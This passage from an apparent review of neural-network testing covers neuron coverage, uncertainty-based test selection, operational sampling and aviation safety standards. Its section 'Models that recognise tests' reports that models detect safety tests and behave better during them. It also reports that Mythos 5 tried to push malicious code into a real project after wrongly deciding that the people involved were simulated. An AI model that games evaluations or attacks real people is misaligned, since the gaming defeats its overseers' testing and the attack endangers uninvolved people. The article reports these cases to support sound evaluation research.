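Across the four models, paraphrases raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 3.2% of its original value, and malicious queries raised it by 15.2%. Suite size doesn't explain the difference. When malicious queries replaced 500 of the ordinary ones, keeping the suite at 1,500, coverage was 10.7% higher than with ordinary queries alone. Counting top-k patterns didn't distinguish paraphrases from malicious queries. Nearly every input had its own pattern, as with photographs on a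 large network, so the count rose by 33% in both cases.

Neuron coverage is more likely to rise because of the subject or unusual wording of the queries than because safety training has failed. It also rose on the two models that had no safety training, and so had no safeguards for a query to defeat. The largest rise, 24.1%, was on one of them, Pythia-12B. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for these two models.

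The results also depended on the layer and token at which coverage was measured. In the feed-forward layers, malicious queries raised neuron coverage by only 3.0%. In the three larger models, malicious queries were harder to tell from paraphrases when coverage was measured later, as the model wrote its answer. A tester who averaged over every layer and token could therefore miss a difference that is clear at a particular layer or token.

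They then used these activations to build a detector. It counts the active neurons in the attention layer of each block and gives the counts to a small classifier trained on 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 malicious queries. For the smallest model, which has 12 blocks, the detector uses only 12 numbers. The detector averaged 93.61% accuracy across six collections of queries and three models. None of the other detection methods they tried averaged more than 77% on any model.

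This is good evidence that activations can help detect malicious queries, but much weaker evidence that coverage measures test adequacy. The detector classifies one query at a time and was trained on thousands of labelled examples. An adequacy measure has to assess a whole test suite, including whether it lacks a kind of input that nobody has thought of. The detector could correctly classify every query in a suite of 500 almost identical malicious queries, but the suite would still be very poor.

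Even as a detector, it raises many false alarms. On Pythia-12B, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the ordinary questions in a collection it hadn't trained on. At that rate, if one query in a thousand were malicious, fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real.

### Three layers, three kinds of test

Neither study tests a complete product, which is usually an ordinary program with a language model inside it. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such products into three layers and argues that each needs a different approach. The table applies this scheme to the bank's assistant.

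| Layer | What it does in the bank's assistant | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System shell | Looks up the account, calls the model, tries again if there is no reply | Ordinary unit, integration and load tests |
| Prompt orchestration | Combines the question, account details, instructions and earlier messages into the text the model receives | Ordinary ideas, reinterpreted for meaning |
| Inference core | Writes the answer | New methods that deal in probabilities |

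In the shell, a test can still require one exact result, such as the right balance for a given account number. In the middle layer, Ma and colleagues keep the aims of the old methods but change what the methods measure. A test might score how close two strings are in meaning instead of checking that they are identical. A regression test, which checks that a new version hasn't broken anything, might give the model 100 differently worded requests for the same piece of code and require at least 95% of the results to work.

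For large language models, Ma and colleagues suggest measuring coverage by turning prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, grouping similar ones, and checking that the tests include every group. This is close to the input-space coverage that Byun and colleagues proposed for pictures. Like that method, it misses any kind of input that the original collection of prompts lacks, such as questions about cheques in a foreign currency.

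They want the model itself tested for factual accuracy, consistency over a long conversation, bias and safety. They are sceptical of neuron coverage here because its link to actual defects is often weak.

The division is sensible, although it is an argument rather than an experimental result. Its main risk is that testers will treat the layers separately, because many faults cross from one layer to another, as Ma and colleagues point out. Suppose the shell swaps the day and month in a date. The prompt then contains the wrong date, and the model repeats it in a clear sentence. A judge that sees only the answer has no evidence of the error, which came from the shell rather than the model.

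*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives an example of testing a whole product, a marketing assistant made of several cooperating models. Before each release, a program ran the assistant through 59 to 133 test scenarios and measured five things: the share of tasks completed, whether it kept track of earlier messages, response time, safety, and "evidence coverage". Evidence coverage is the share of answers needing outside information that cite a source, and is unrelated to neurons.

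A release passed if all five measures met fixed thresholds. Over 38 runs, the system rejected two versions outright, and it would have let both through without the evidence measure. Two bad versions of one product are too few to show that citations are generally the best warning sign. A language model also judged 60 cases, and its verdicts agreed with the system's only slightly more often than chance. The model missed slow responses and questions sent to the wrong component, which don't show in the text. But it caught poor answers that the fixed checks had passed, so there is good reason to use both.

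### Models that recognise tests

All the methods so far depend on a program behaving the same way under test as in use. Ordinary software occasionally doesn't. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Somebody had to write that behaviour into the code, where an investigator could look for it. But a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and an investigator can't find that behaviour by reading the code.

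OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a news report. A model that detects a test may give the answers its testers want.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations, recognises 80% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2 × 2% = 0.4% of their tests. A million tests would give them a very precise estimate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate.

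The problem is worst for tests of behaviour. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. Recognising a test doesn't give a model an ability it lacks, so a high score on a hard mathematics test is still informative. But a model that recognises a test of its behaviour can much more easily fake a good result.

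Conversely, a model can mistake a real situation for a test. AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The people it targeted had nothing to do with the test, and the attempt did no harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations to find out why this happened. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

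Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated can make the same mistake in use. The stated belief also may not be the real reason for the behaviour, since the model often attacked even when it could say that the harm would be real.

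Good results are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested, and the test results would look the same in either case.

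Realistic test inputs matter more for language models than for picture classifiers. An unrealistic account record or a badly simulated website can show a language model that it is being tested and change the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. A strange digit may waste a test, but a digit classifier can't recognise it as a test. Higher coverage doesn't help if it comes from obviously artificial inputs.

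Developers therefore also watch models outside formal tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI runs fixed sets of tests, monitors models during training and when its own staff use them, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. The fixed tests are the closest of these to an ordinary test suite. None of these methods measures how much of the network the tests have exercised.

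## Can tests chosen by uncertainty or by sampling do better?

Suppose the bank has saved 100,000 digits from last month's cheques and can pay people to label only 200 of them. It may want to find as many misread digits as possible, or to estimate its cheque reader's error rate across all the digits. Researchers have methods for both purposes, and these methods don't rely on an analogy between neurons and lines of code.

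### Sorting inputs by uncertainty

If a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for "7" and 0.45 for "1", its answer is more likely to be wrong than if it gives "7" a probability of 0.99. *DeepGini* turns this into a score. If the network gives input $x$ the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

This is the chance that two classes drawn at random with these probabilities will differ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when all the classes are equally likely. The tester labels the unlabelled inputs with the highest scores first. The paper gives an example with four inputs and three classes. The last column of the table adds a simpler score, one minus the highest probability.

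| Input | Class probabilities | DeepGini score | One minus the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 |

Both scores put the inputs in the order D, A, C, B.

To compare orderings, researchers use a measure from ordinary software testing, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If the network gets $k$ of $n$ inputs wrong, and $o_i$ is the position of the $i$-th wrong one, then

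$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{k\,n} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

Average Percentage of Faults Detected (APFD) gives a higher score to test orderings that reveal failures earlier. If a network misreads two of ten digits, an ordering that puts those two first and third scores 85%, and one that puts them last scores 10%. Random orderings average 50%. Despite its name, APFD counts failures, such as misread digits, rather than the faults that cause them.

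On MNIST with LeNet-5, DeepGini scored 98.4%, where 100% is the best possible ordering, and took less than half a second. Sorting by neuron coverage scored about 38%. Coverage also quickly stops being useful for choosing tests. At a threshold of 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 pictures covered every neuron that the whole set covers, so the rest could not increase coverage.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared DeepGini with 38 other methods, repeating each experiment on 100 separately trained networks. The table shows some of the APFD scores.

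| Method | MNIST | MNIST with corrupted pictures added | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| One minus the highest probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 38.6% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 26.5% |

Uncertainty clearly beat both neuron coverage and surprise, which scores how far an input's activations are from those in training. But DeepGini's formula did no better than the simplest uncertainty score. The two had to tie on the film reviews because, with only two classes, both scores rise whenever the higher probability falls. With ten classes they still gave nearly the same results, and the differences were not statistically significant.

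Uncertainty was less useful for choosing inputs for retraining. On MNIST with corrupted pictures, retraining with randomly chosen pictures added raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%. Choosing the pictures with DeepGini instead added another 0.9 points, so about two-thirds of the total improvement came from having more pictures.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

Testers can't use uncertainty scores to find mistakes that a network makes confidently. Suppose the digit classifier's training data had no barred sevens, and the classifier assigns a picture of one a probability of 0.98 for "4" and 0.02 for "9". The picture's DeepGini score is only 0.04, so it goes near the end of the queue, and the bank will probably never label it.

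Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, try to catch such errors with a method called DuFP. It compares an input's activations in the second-to-last layer with those of the training data. One score is high when the input is about as close to another class as to the predicted one. The other is high when few training examples of the predicted class are nearby, as might happen with the barred seven. DuFP rescales both and combines them:

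$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda) \times \text{ambiguity} + \lambda \times \text{atypicality}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.2 for most of the datasets, so ambiguity counted for more.

They tested DuFP and 22 other methods on four image datasets and two text datasets. Each dataset had an ordinary version, a corrupted version, and a version in which half the inputs came from adversarial attacks. The table shows some of the APFD scores.

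| Collection | DeepGini, ordinary | DeepGini, corrupted | DeepGini, half adversarial | DuFP, half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 70.1% | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| House numbers | 88.7% | 87.8% | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 86.9% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| News stories | 85.1% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 76.5% |

On two of these collections, DeepGini did no better than chance when half the inputs were adversarial. Its designers had reported a score of 99.1% for a mixture of ordinary and adversarial digits. Weiss and Tonella thought adversarial examples made the method look better than it was, because many attacks stop as soon as the network picks a wrong class, which leaves the right class a close second. Li and colleagues included attacks that continue until the network is confident in the wrong answer. This difference in attacks probably explains much of the disagreement,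 and a result for "adversarial inputs" therefore depends on which attacks the researchers chose.

DuFP had the highest score in 14 of the 18 cases, but it led only slightly on ordinary inputs (78.8% against 77.2% on CIFAR-10). Several other recent methods, some of which take more than half an hour to run, did no better overall than the simple uncertainty scores.

The comparison was unfair to surprise-based selection because it sorted inputs by surprise coverage, which groups the scores into buckets, although Weiss and Tonella had found that the raw scores often work better. DuFP's atypicality score is much like a surprise score, so a fair test would have included raw surprise scores.

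Neuron coverage scored 26.5% on film reviews, well below chance. Reversing its ranking would have scored 73.5%, as high as DeepGini, so coverage was related to errors there, but in the opposite direction to the one its designers expected. A tester can't exploit this, because the direction varies between datasets. Li and colleagues measured 67% for neuron coverage on house numbers and 28% on short encyclopedia texts.

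### Choosing varied errors

The most uncertain inputs may all be uncertain for the same reason. If the bank uses 80 of its 200 labels on smudged fours, it finds the same fault many times. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for a set of inputs that is both uncertain and varied.

DeepGD starts with random sets of, say, 100 inputs. It repeatedly combines and alters the better sets, keeping those with a high average DeepGini score and high variety. To measure variety, it uses a separate network to describe each picture by a list of features, and puts the lists for a set $S$ into the rows of a table $F_S$. The variety is then

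$$\text{GD}(S) = \det\left(F_S F_S^{\top}\right)$$

This determinant is the square of the volume that the lists span. Two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. A more similar pair, with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.36, and two identical pictures score 0.

The evaluation counts each group of similar misread pictures as one fault, as the same team's earlier study of variety did. The table shows the faults that 100 chosen pictures revealed, as a share of the most that 100 pictures could have revealed.

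| Network | Random | Neuron coverage (0.75) | DeepGini | One minus the highest | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 12% | 15% | 28% | 41% | 42% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 13% | 13% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 10% | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 11% | 4% | 43% | 43% | 47% |

Most of the improvement over random choice comes from using uncertainty. With 100 pictures, DeepGD was on average only 2 percentage points ahead of the next-best method that needs no access to the network's internals. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend it mainly because the second-best method kept changing, so a tester who picked another method might have picked the worst one. Their argument is fair, but as in the earlier study, this way of counting faults may favour a method that selects for variety. The researchers also deliberately undertrained some of the networks.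 Their LeNet-5 classified only 87.9% of MNIST digits correctly, so there were far more mistakes to find than in a good digit classifier.

### Estimating how often a network fails

The bank can't use any of these methods to find out how many digits its cheque reader misreads. It can't average the uncertainty scores because, as Weiss and Tonella note, a network's output probabilities typically understate its chance of being wrong. The bank needs labels for a sample that represents all the digits.

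Operational testing draws test inputs at random from the operational profile. If the network fails on $s$ of $n$ inputs, the estimated failure rate is $s/n$. When the true rate is $\theta$, the typical error of this estimate (its standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

For a network that misreads 4.9% of digits, a random sample of 200 has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The bank could be fairly confident only that the rate was between about 2% and 8%.

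A test with no failures is informative too. If the true failure rate is $\theta$ and the tests are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence:

$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Coverage criteria can't provide such a bound, because nobody knows what failure rate corresponds to, say, 80% neuron coverage.

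This method comes from software engineering. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes operational testing as well established in software reliability engineering, where testers use it to estimate how often a program will fail. It carries over easily to neural networks because it makes no assumptions about the program's internals. So a method borrowed from software testing can also suit neural networks.

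### Finding failures and estimating their rate together

Random sampling finds failures slowly. In a sample of 200 digits, the network would misread about ten, and labeling the other 190 would give a developer nothing to repair. Sampling more heavily where failures are likely finds more of them, but the tester then has to correct for the uneven sample.

Suppose the cheque reader is uncertain about 10% of the bank's digits and misreads 40% of those. It is confident about the other 90% and misreads 1% of them. A tester who labels only uncertain digits will see a failure rate of 40%. The true rate weights each group by its size:

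$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 4\% + 0.9\% = 4.9\%$$

The tester doesn't know these rates in advance but can estimate them by labelling 100 digits from each group, chosen at random. If 40 of the uncertain digits and 1 of the confident digits are misread, the raw failure rate is 41 out of 200, or 20.5%. But the 100 uncertain digits represent 10,000, so each failure among them counts for 100 digits. The 100 confident digits represent 90,000, so each failure among them counts for 900. The estimated total is 40 × 100 + 1 × 900 = 4,900 misread digits out of 100,000, which is 4.9% again.

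| How the tester uses 200 labels | Expected failures found | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 4.9% | 1.5 points |
| Uncertain digits only, no weighting | 80 | 40% | Not meaningful |
| 100 from each group, weighted | 41 | 4.9% | 1.0 point |

The weighted sample finds four times as many failures as the random one and gives a more precise estimate. A random sample would need nearly 450 labels to be as precise. The confident group still matters, because a single failure there moves the estimate by 0.9 points. A tester who skipped that group would miss confident errors such as the barred seven.

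The gain in precision depends on how well the network's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose the bank starts accepting cheques from a country where people write barred sevens, and the error rate in the confident group rises from 1% to 5%. The true overall error rate is now 8.5%. The weighted estimate is still right on average, because the tester samples both groups at random, but its standard error is 2.0 points, the same as for a random sample. Li and colleagues (2019) found that sampling by confidence did very well when a network suited the data it received in use, and much worse when it did not. They point out that operational testing is needed precisely because the fit may be poor.

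Their own method uses the activations of the last hidden layer to choose a representative sample, and it needed only about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. They argue that these activations remain useful when the data changes, since developers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only the output layer.

Guerriero and colleagues' method, DeepEST, actively looks for failures. It picks four-fifths of its tests by starting from inputs that seem likely to fail, judged by low confidence or high surprise, and moving to similar ones. It picks the rest at random, in case the search gets stuck in an area with few failures, and then corrects the estimate because some inputs were more likely to be picked than others. They report that DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and that its estimates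 were similarly precise.

### Language models for code

The second half of that result did not hold in a later comparison, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tried 13 sampling methods on 17 language models that other developers had trained to classify code. The models predicted whether two pieces of code do the same thing, whether code has a security weakness, or whether it has problems that make it hard to maintain. The table shows results for 200 labels when the methods used the model's confidence. The error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

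| Method | Matching code: failures, error | Security: failures, error | Maintenance: failures, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41, 2.5 | 77, 3.4 | 80, 3.4 |
| DeepEST | 76, 5.6 | 95, 8.5 | 102, 8.2 |
| Grouped by confidence | 42, 1.9 | 76, 3.1 | 80, 2.8 |

DeepEST found more failures than random sampling on every task, but its estimates were more than twice as far off. Asgari and colleagues report that DeepSample, an earlier comparison on image classifiers, also found DeepEST uncompetitive for estimation. Even a correction that is right on average can give poor estimates, because a few failures with very large weights can change the result substantially.

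The method in the last row divides the items into groups that span the whole range of confidence, then samples at random within each group. It found no more failures than random sampling, but it estimated the failure rate more accurately. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, random sampling would need roughly 20% to 70% more labels to match it. So a tester may have to choose between finding failures and measuring their rate, although the digit example shows that one sample can do both when the groups are clear-cut.

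Uncertainty also seems to be a weaker guide for code than for pictures. On the security task, DeepEST found 95 failures and random sampling found 77, a modest gain. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) measured how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones in two 7-billion-parameter code models. The scores ranged from 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, to 66% across two tasks, one where the models find security weaknesses and one where they generate their output.

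All these code models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the figures may not apply to those. DeepGini also needs a fixed list of classes, which a chatbot's free-text answers don't have, and Asgari and colleagues left out tasks where a model writes code. Operational testing doesn't need such a list. The bank could draw 200 real questions from its assistant's records, have people mark each answer right or wrong, and apply the same formulas. Real questions also lack the artificial details that might let a language model recognise a test.

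### Labels, rare failures and changing use

A person can label two hundred digits in a few minutes, but some labels take far more work. Li and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to test a network for reading scans, where doctors may have to surgically remove a sample to find out whether a growth is malignant. For code, a security expert may have to examine each item. Halving the number of labels helps a lot in such cases, but obtaining 3,000 of them may still be impractical.

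Very rare failures are a harder problem. A tester needs about three million labelled tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a network fails less than once in a million inputs. Weighted sampling can reduce that number only if the tester has some idea where the failures are. The tests also have to be independent. If 30 people wrote the 3,000 digits, the tests mostly measure how well the network reads those 30 people's handwriting, so the true failure rate could easily be above 0.1%.

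The estimate also applies only to the network and the use that the tester sampled. If the bank retrains the network, it can't count the 3,000 earlier passes as evidence about the new version. If its customers or their cheques change, last month's sample may make the network look better than it now is. Guerriero and colleagues consider this a bigger risk for networks than for ordinary software, because a network's behaviour depends so heavily on its training data. The bank can label a small new sample every month, but this will reveal only large changes.

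An attacker changes the operational profile on purpose. If nobody altered a digit to fool the cheque reader last month, a sample of last month's digits can't show how often such an attempt would succeed, however many of them the bank labels. The bank has to create altered digits and test the network on them to find out.

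## Do safety standards accept these tests as evidence?

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that it has tested its software enough, and structural coverage is part of the usual evidence. If neuron coverage worked for networks as statement coverage and MC/DC work for code, manufacturers could use it as evidence too. So far, aviation regulators have asked for other kinds of evidence.

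### What the standards for ordinary code require

Research papers often overstate the role of MC/DC. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires it only at the highest of its five levels, which depend on the worst effect a software failure could have. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless describes MC/DC as "mandated" by DO-178C, its predecessor DO-178B, and ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in road vehicles.

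| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Decision coverage requires tests that make each decision come out both true and false. Sun and colleagues are more careful than most, linking MC/DC to software "with the highest criticality". Regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that software meets their rules, but it isn't a law, and a manufacturer can in principle propose another way.

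ISO 26262 makes recommendations, which depend on four levels of risk from A (lowest) to D (highest). The 2018 edition recommends these measures for testing individual units of code:

| Measure | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
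| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

ISO 26262 sets no fixed percentage. A developer whose coverage is too low can add tests or justify the gap.

Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and check which parts of the code the tests didn't run. An untested part may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer had added a branch to the zero counter that returns −1 for lists of more than 1,000 numbers. If no requirement mentioned this, the tests would probably never reach the branch, and the coverage report would list it as untested.

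Neuron coverage can't identify behaviour that nobody asked for, because a neural network has no separate branch for it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from 2023, makes this objection and adds that structural coverage can't reveal missing requirements or insufficient data. Tools like DeepXplore generate inputs to raise coverage, whereas DO-178C uses coverage to check tests already based on the requirements.

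*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, gives another reason for rejecting structural coverage. It argues that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. A single test can cover all the code that runs the network, but even the whole MNIST test set didn't reach 100% neuron coverage when neurons had to exceed a threshold to count as covered. A better reason to reject neuron coverage is that the experiments found no reliable link between it and failures.

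### General guidance on testing AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been more open to coverage measures. Their 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, TR 29119-11, describes several measures based on neurons. But a technical report only gives information, so describing neuron coverage in one doesn't make it acceptable as evidence of safety.

In November 2025, ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 42119-2, under the general title *Artificial intelligence*. It gives requirements and guidance for applying their existing software-testing standards to AI, with tests chosen according to the risks of the particular system. According to the introduction to the final draft, the concepts and test-design techniques in those standards can apply to any AI system. The draft also has sections on testing data quality, testing models, and "specialist test coverage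 measures". Other parts of the series cover verification, attempts to make a system misbehave, and systems that generate text.

So these standards support keeping the general principles of software testing and adding methods for data and models. They are not rules for approving a car or an aircraft, so a regulator still has to decide whether a particular coverage figure counts as evidence.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in 2024. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes it as the specification for assuring AI in cars and groups it with emerging standards. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and covers verification, the quality and completeness of data, and the argument that the whole vehicle is safe. ISO 26262's recommendations on MC/DC still apply to the ordinary code around the network.

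### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published much more detailed guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, released in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It proposes a process called learning assurance. The developer has to show that the tests cover the requirements and the conditions in which the network will operate, but the process does not include neuron coverage.

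Suppose a company is developing a network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. The company starts by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. These might include the time of day, the weather, the distance to the runway, and how much the camera's vibration blurs the picture. Experts then review the list and the range allowed for each condition.

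The company collects data for those conditions and divides it into three sets, for training the network, choosing between versions, and the final test. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data with the other two. EASA warns that developers who change the network because of poor test results may need a new test set. Both precautions guard against testing a network on pictures already used to develop it, a mistake that Ghamizi and colleagues found in several papers.

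To check whether the data is complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of each condition into sections and counting the examples in every combination. This resembles the input-space coverage proposed by Byun and colleagues, except that people choose the conditions instead of a second network learning them. With ten conditions and five sections each, there are $5^{10}$, or almost 9.8 million, combinations. When the company measures performance, EASA asks it to cover only all pairs of conditions, which is far more practical:

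$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

In a smaller example, three conditions with two values each give eight combinations. Four tests can cover every pair of values, but they leave the other four combinations untested.

| Test | Light | Weather | Camera blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Low |
| 2 | Day | Fog | High |
| 3 | Night | Clear | High |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Low |

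These tests include night with fog, night with high blur, and fog with high blur, but never all three together, so they won't reveal a failure that occurs only when all three are present. Neuron coverage can miss the clown for the same reason, but here the tester can see from the table exactly which combinations are missing and what each one means.

One picture for each pair would also provide very little evidence about performance, and EASA doesn't set a minimum number. Even if the network finds the runway in all of 100 independently chosen pictures of fog at night, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the network fails on less than about 3% of such pictures.

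### Bounds on errors in use

EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network could perform in use than during development. One classic bound depends on the number of training examples, $n$, and on the VC dimension, $d$, which measures how complex a set of patterns this kind of model can fit. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap is less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

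Suppose $d$ is 60,000, roughly the number of weights in LeNet-5, and the training set is MNIST's 60,000 pictures. The formula gives a limit of 83 percentage points, which is useless for a digit classifier that is 99% accurate. Lowering the limit to one point would take more than seven billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data.

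For now, it suggests bounds that are calculated from test results and don't depend on the model's complexity, such as how many weights it has. With 10,000 independent test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. As with operational testing, this holds only if the test pictures represent those the network will receive in use.

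### Where the older methods remain

Several of EASA's other requests resemble software-testing methods. Developers have to check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't disrupt the network's output. This requirement is a metamorphic relation. They also have to test the network in bad weather, on inputs outside its intended conditions, and on adversarial examples. To show that training is stable, they can change some training data or add labelling errors and see how the result changes. DeepCrime introduces similar faults to evaluate a test suite rather than the training process.

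A network trained on a large computer usually has to be converted to run on an aircraft's equipment. EASA asks developers to show that the conversion hasn't harmed the network, for example by running the same test set through both versions. This is differential testing, which works best with a trusted reference, in this case the original network.

Ordinary software standards still apply to the code that runs the network. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept any machine-learning component with parts at level A or B. At level C, DO-178C requires only statement coverage, which running the network on one picture nearly achieves. DO-178C therefore wouldn't require MC/DC for the networks that EASA is willing to consider.

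EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, according to its announcement. The consultation closed in August, and EASA still describes Issue 03 as proposed in its paper for a September 2026 conference.

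### The United States and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe a small neural network from the company that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules.

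The network is at level D, so DO-178C would have required no structural coverage even if Collins had written the function as ordinary code. The agreement shows that a regulator can accept evidence about data and performance for a low-risk network, but it doesn't show what could replace MC/DC in a critical one.

The FAA has also told companies which properties of a trained model it expects them to specify and measure. These properties include how closely the output matches the expected one, the expected error in use, the statistical confidence in the output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The company must also show that its data covers the valid inputs and consider how the model behaves outside its intended conditions.

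A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a standard that both regulators could accept. In 2021 it published a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, on why existing aviation standards can't be relied on for machine learning. The new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August 2025, gives a target publication date of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments then being dealt with. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as an unpublished draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December.

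The draft described in the slides covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it goes no higher than level C. It takes a "performance-based approach", on the grounds that safety in machine learning depends on meeting performance thresholds and limiting errors. Existing standards would still apply to the surrounding software and hardware.

EASA worries that the draft standard won't be ready in time for the agency's own rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA has a good point, because a careful process can still produce a network that misses runways in fog. But test results are also hard to trust without knowing where the test data came from and whether the developers had already used it.

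### Evidence for the replacements

EASA's objectives on pairwise coverage cite no study showing that pairwise tests find more failures in neural networks than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Testers of ordinary software have long tested pairs of settings because many failures depend on only one or two settings. A neural network's failures may depend on many features at once, so this reasoning may not apply. The closest evidence comes from studies of input-space coverage, which had mixed results when compared with random selection.

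Pairwise coverage also depends on the list of conditions. If nobody thinks to include snow on the runway markings, the tests can cover every pair without including a snowy runway. EASA acknowledges that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". MLEAP, a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, studied ways to check whether data is complete and representative. EASA concludes from that work that checking completeness requires several methods and, in most cases, a lot of expert judgement.

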